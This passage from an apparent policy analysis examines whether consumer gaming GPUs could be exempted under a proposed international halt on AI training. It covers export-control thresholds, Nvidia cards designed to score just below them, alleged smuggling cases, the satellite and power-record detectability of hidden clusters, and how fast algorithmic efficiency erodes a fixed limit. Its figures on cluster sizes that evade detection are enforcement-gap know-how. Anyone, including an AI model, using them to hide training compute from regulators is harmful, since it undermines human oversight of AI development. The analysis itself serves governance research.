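Nvidia also made slower gaming cards that didn't need the exception. In December 2023 it released the RTX 4090 D for China, which it said was about 5% slower than the 4090 in demanding games. The Register, a technology news site, reported an 11% cut to the chip, which would bring its TPP to about 4,700. With the RTX 5090 D of 2025, Nvidia went further by lowering AI performance while keeping the shaders unchanged. It advertised 2,375 trillion AI operations a second, compared with 3,352 for the 5090, which implies a TPP of about 4,750.

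These cards show that a manufacturer can cut a gaming card's AI speed by more than a quarter without hurting gaming performance much. They also show that a threshold achieves little when companies design cards to score just below it. If a program set its line at 4,800, there would soon be millions of cards scoring 4,700, and 54 of those would match 16 H100s.

Burke and Benson report that in April 2025 Washington began requiring licenses for the H20 and for any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth or link bandwidth. By June several outlets reported that Nvidia planned a version of the 5090 for China with 24 GB of memory instead of 32. In July the trade paper DigiTimes reported another Nvidia chip for China, the RTX 6000D. Tom's Hardware said it would use the ordinary graphics memory found on gaming cards, so a threshold based on high-bandwidth memory would not cover it.

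A January rule change (Federal Register, 2026) has since loosened controls on some data-center chips, including the H200. Officials can now consider exports to China case by case, instead of presuming a refusal, if a chip scores below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 GB/s. The RTX 5090 scores less than a third of the 21,000 limit but is still controlled because it scores above 4,800.

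Other changes concern the buyer and the user more than the chip. In May, BIS (2026) restated that the license requirement applies to companies headquartered in China even when they operate elsewhere. Haslam (2026), in *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*, reports that the bureau issued a rule in November against renting chips remotely to get around the limits. Neither change would help much with a gaming card that somebody already has at home.

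Gaming cards reach buyers that the rules are meant to exclude. In August 2025 American prosecutors charged two people in California over shipments to China that, according to court documents, included H100s and RTX 4090s. Connor (2026) reports in *RTX 5090 and RTX 4090 GPUs named in alleged $300 million NVIDIA* that prosecutors have since accused the head of a California technology company of smuggling more than $300 million of Nvidia servers, in a case that also names the 4090 and 5090. These are allegations, and they concern exports rather than secret training.

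The American chain Micro Center now asks people buying an RTX 5090 for identification and a promise not to export it. TweakTown's *Micro Center starts asking RTX 5090 buyers for ID* (2026) says this follows federal guidance against diversion, though the government doesn't appear to require the declaration. A retirement program could use similar checks to spot someone buying dozens of cards without restricting people who buy one.

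IAPS, which studied the stockpiling of gaming cards in China, advises the bureau to keep the "designed or marketed" test for now. It says precise technical definitions are very hard to protect against chip designers who aim just below them, and it knows of no good enough proposal. It wants the bureau to eventually adopt a technical test instead, and to refuse the exception for any future gaming card that is highly suitable for large AI workloads. It also asks manufacturers to make gaming cards more different from AI chips.

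The advice holds up well against what Nvidia did with link speed, TPP and memory, but it suits export controls better than a retirement program. An exporter has to file papers describing the product, so officials can question the description. In a retirement program the danger comes from what the owner does, and an RTX 4090 has the same label whether it is in a bedroom or in a rack with 95 others. A marketing test can decide which products a household may keep without being asked about them, but a program also needs a limit on how many cards.

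### Limits on the total

A limit on the combined speed of one owner's chips doesn't depend on what each chip is for. The MIRI draft's limit of 16 H100s would let an owner keep 48 RTX 4090s or 37 RTX 5090s. A May 2026 paper from MIRI recommends limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters as well as their speed.

Other proposals set higher thresholds than the MIRI draft. In *How to Catch a GPU*, a study for the Dutch nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compare eight plans for international agreements, only four of which give numbers, including the MIRI draft. *A Narrow Path* would regulate clusters from 10^17 FLOP/s, about 300 RTX 4090s in 16-bit arithmetic, and *Keep the Future Human* from 10^18, about 3,000. Both would allow training runs up to 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times the MIRI ceiling, so the gap between their cluster limits and MIRI's mostly reflects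 a disagreement about which models are dangerous.

A threshold on total computing power can also depend on how the chips are connected. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), President Biden's 2023 order on AI asked cloud companies to report clusters that could perform more than 10^20 operations a second and had networking above 100 gigabits per second. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Under a definition like that, cards in 10,000 different homes would not count as a cluster, however fast they were together. The MIRI draft avoids this gap by also counting chips that people have networked for one job.

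#### Where enforcement breaks down

Koopmanschap and Barten ask how small a cluster must be for governments to be unable to find it. They cover only accelerators and leave gaming cards to later research. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment that looks out of place on a small building, so satellites can usually spot it. In the one test they rely on, a program that classified satellite images found every data center above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones.

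A site with 1,000 H100s is hard to identify from its cooling units, which look like those on a hospital or a supermarket. A site with 100 fits in a 12-meter shipping container. It is also hard to identify from electricity records, because millions of ordinary businesses use about 100 kilowatts.

A developer who tries to hide can do better than that. Koopmanschap and Barten think governments couldn't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100s with full confidence. They note that researchers have traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them, and they guess that about a million would remain unaccounted for after more work. Their estimates are based on public information, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

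A warehouse of gaming cards would be a little easier to detect than one of H100s, because gaming cards use more power for the same speed. With the same allowance for cooling, about 15,000 RTX 4090s would draw 10 megawatts but match only 5,000 H100s. Cards spread among homes would not stand out in this way, because each house would use only somewhat more electricity than its neighbors, as it would if somebody played games all day.

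The MIRI limit of 16 H100s is about 600 times smaller than the smallest cluster that satellites can reliably find. Koopmanschap and Barten think governments can track new accelerators much more easily, partly because three companies make nearly all high-bandwidth memory and one company does most of the advanced packaging. Gaming cards use neither, so tracking new ones would have to start at the chip factories and continue through tens of millions of retail sales a year.

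Better training methods would eventually bring dangerous training runs into this range. A run of 10^27 FLOP takes 100,000 H100s about four months. If methods improved threefold a year, 10,000 H100s could train an equally capable model in the same time after about two years. That is about the smallest cluster that satellites can find. After another six years, 16 H100s would be enough.

### How long the exemption would last

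If a limit has to shrink as fast as methods improve, its lifetime for gamers is the time it takes to fall to one card:

years = log(number of cards allowed at the start) ÷ log(yearly improvement)

With 48 cards and threefold improvement a year, that is log 48 ÷ log 3, or 3.5 years. At 1.5-fold improvement, it is 9.5 years. The table also includes the 60-fold rate at the top of the published range and a 1.7-fold rate, which is the threefold rate slowed by half.

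| Starting limit | 60-fold a year | 3-fold a year | 1.7-fold a year | 1.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 RTX 4090s (16 H100s) | 11 months | 3.5 years | 7 years | 9.5 years |
| 300 RTX 4090s | 1.4 years | 5.2 years | 10 years | 14 years |
| 3,000 RTX 4090s | 2 years | 7.3 years | 15 years | 20 years |

Raising the starting limit about 60-fold only doubles how long it holds, and the higher limit helps only if the larger cluster is harmless today. If 48 cards is already the most that is safe, a program that allows 300 begins 1.7 years behind at the threefold rate.

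Smaller businesses would reach the limit before households. With threefold improvement a year, an internet café with 20 RTX 4090s would exceed it after about ten months, and a family with five after two years. Faster new cards would also bring the date forward. The matrix speed of Nvidia's fastest gaming card roughly tripled between the RTX 3090 of 2020 and the RTX 5090 of 2025, or about 28% a year. If that continued, the newest card would reach the limit after 2.7 years rather than 3.5. A program could prevent this acceleration by capping the speed of new cards.

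The calculation assumes that a limit of 16 H100s is right today and that every improvement in methods works as well on a small machine as on a large one. Because of the second assumption, the exemption would probably last longer than the calculation suggests. Some improvements came from using very large clusters more efficiently, and a single card with 24 GB of memory can't hold the models that benefited.

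On the MIRI draft's assumptions, an RTX 4090 performs about 10^22 FLOP in a year. At threefold annual improvement, it would take about four years before that was enough to match a model trained today with 10^24 FLOP, and about ten years to match one trained with 10^27. At 1.5-fold, it would take about 11 and 28 years. So when the limit first reaches a single card, its owner would still be more than six years from matching GPT-6 Astra.

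#### How fast methods improve

The figure of three comes from Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI, who studied language models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the computation needed to reach a given level of accuracy halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold improvement a year. Their range was 5 to 14 months, or 5.3-fold down to 1.8-fold a year. The draft's 3-fold is close to their central estimate, and 1.5-fold is slower than their range.

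The 60-fold figure that Barnett cites comes from Aaron Scher, the first author of the MIRI draft. Scher argued in December 2025 that the rate might be that high for developers catching up with what others have already done. Catching up is easier because developers can copy published techniques and train on text written by stronger models. If Scher is right, a limit of 16 H100s would protect gamers for less than a year.

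A secret developer under a halt would be catching up in this sense, so the higher figure is relevant, but it would not apply for long. Much of the gain comes from methods and models that others keep publishing, and a halt would stop most of that publishing. The developer could use whatever existed when the halt began, but would then have to make discoveries without large experiments. A rate near 60 in the first year and much lower afterwards seems more plausible than either figure held constant.

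MIRI proposes restricting the research itself. Barnett thinks governments would need some such restrictions to restrain AI for more than a few months. He would track researchers and interview them regularly, but he admits that this fails if they move to countries that won't cooperate. States might also run secret programs at classified sites closed to inspectors. He considers better methods almost impossible to reverse, because nobody can make people forget a technique. Governments could therefore lower the limit on home computers after a discovery, but they would have little reason to raise it again.

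The longer the program is supposed to last, the more the restrictions must slow research. Scher and colleagues say a halt may need to continue for decades. For 16 H100s to stay above one RTX 4090, methods could improve by no more than 47% a year over 10 years, or 21% a year over 20 years. Ho's team measured about 180% a year, in a period when anyone could publish. No government has tried to slow a field of software research by that much, so there is little evidence about whether it could be done. The small number of capable researchers is a reason for some optimism, but Barnett acknowledges that AI systems able to do the research would largely remove that advantage.

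### Running strong models at home

A limit designed around training is a poor measure of a card's ability to run a finished model, which home computers already do well. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that a single top gaming card could run open models about as capable as the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier. The estimate relies on test scores, and developers often tune small models for those tests, so the lag in everyday use is probably longer.

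Memory decides which models a machine can run, and memory speed decides how fast. To write each token, the machine must read every parameter that it uses, so the top speed is roughly:

tokens per second = memory speed ÷ size of the parameters used for each token

A model with 50 billion parameters takes up 25 GB when rounded to 4 bits each. An RTX 5090 can hold it and read it about 70 times a second. DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, takes up 336 GB at 4 bits, which is ten times what the card can hold but fits on a Mac Studio with 512 GB of memory. DeepSeek-V3 uses only about 37 billion parameters for each token, and the Mac's memory runs at 819 GB/s, so the Mac could in theory write about 44 tokens a second. Real speeds are lower but usable. The Mac scores only 900 on the TPP scale, and a processing-speed threshold that exempted it as harmless would ignore its ability to run large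 models.

Barnett thinks a leaked, catastrophically dangerous model would very likely run on a cluster too small for inspectors to monitor. He also points out that developers can make some models more capable by letting them work on a problem for longer. A slow home computer could then partly compensate for its lack of speed by running for more hours.

The exemption could therefore end gradually, as methods improve, or suddenly, if a model leaks. After a leak, governments would have to monitor small machines of every kind, including Macs, or accept that some people would run the model.

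A halt should slow the spread of strong models to home computers. The 6-to-12-month lag depends on companies continually fitting newer abilities into smaller models, which takes further training. The MIRI draft limits further training of existing models to 10^23 FLOP and forbids research into better methods. Gamers would keep the models they had already downloaded, but the models available to them would improve much more slowly.

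### Fixed and adjustable limits

A fixed limit is easy to understand and hard for lobbyists to change, but computers have outgrown such limits before. In 1999 Apple's Power Mac G4, a desktop computer, was fast enough to fall under American export controls on supercomputers, and the government raised the limit soon afterwards.

The formula behind a threshold can go out of date. The Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains why the United States replaced its old measure of computer speed. The old formula counted operations on short numbers, which cheap home processors had gained the ability to do for video and sound, so it overstated their scientific ability by as much as a factor of two. It also arguably underrated true supercomputers compared with collections of simpler processors.

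TPP has the second fault, since it treats 48 separate gaming cards as equal to 16 closely linked H100s. It doesn't have the first, because AI training does use low-precision numbers. A revised metric that accounted for memory and the links between chips would rate gaming cards as less dangerous, and it would measure the danger more accurately until someone found a way around slow connections.

Limits on training runs go out of date too. The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Ansari notes that this threshold is static, while the computation used in the largest runs has doubled about every six months. The European Commission can change the threshold, but the law has no formula for updating it automatically. A group of researchers has already suggested raising it to 10^26.

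Europe's limit has to rise to avoid burdening ordinary models, whereas a retirement program's limit would have to fall, which is politically harder because each reduction covers people who were previously exempt. The American export rules offer a precedent for a limit that officials can adjust, and they changed in 2023, 2024, 2025 and 2026. One set of national caps, announced in January 2025, never took effect because the next administration withdrew it in May. The January 2026 change made it easier to export some chips for which officials had previously presumed they would refuse licenses. Companies with a lot of money at stake pushed for looser rules throughout, and a retirement program would have to lower its limit against similar pressure.

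An automatic schedule would avoid a new political fight each year. For example, the agreement could lower the limit by a third every year, which matches methods improving 1.5-fold a year and would bring the limit down to one RTX 4090 in 9.5 years. The risk is choosing the wrong rate. A schedule based on threefold annual improvement would reach one RTX 4090 in 3.5 years, even if the research ban worked and methods had barely changed. If the true rate were threefold, a schedule based on 1.5-fold improvement would leave the limit 8 times too high after three years. The true rate would be hard to check, because a successful research ban would also end the publications from which Epoch AI and others estimate it.

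The draft's alternative is to let a technical agency lower the limit when it sees a reason. That protects gamers for longer if methods don't improve, but the agency would have to notice a discovery that its owner wants to hide. A program could combine the two approaches by letting the limit fall automatically to about five gaming cards and requiring a new decision to go any lower. At threefold improvement, that decision would come after two years. By then governments would know how much of the research ban they had managed to enforce and how many of the accelerators they had found.
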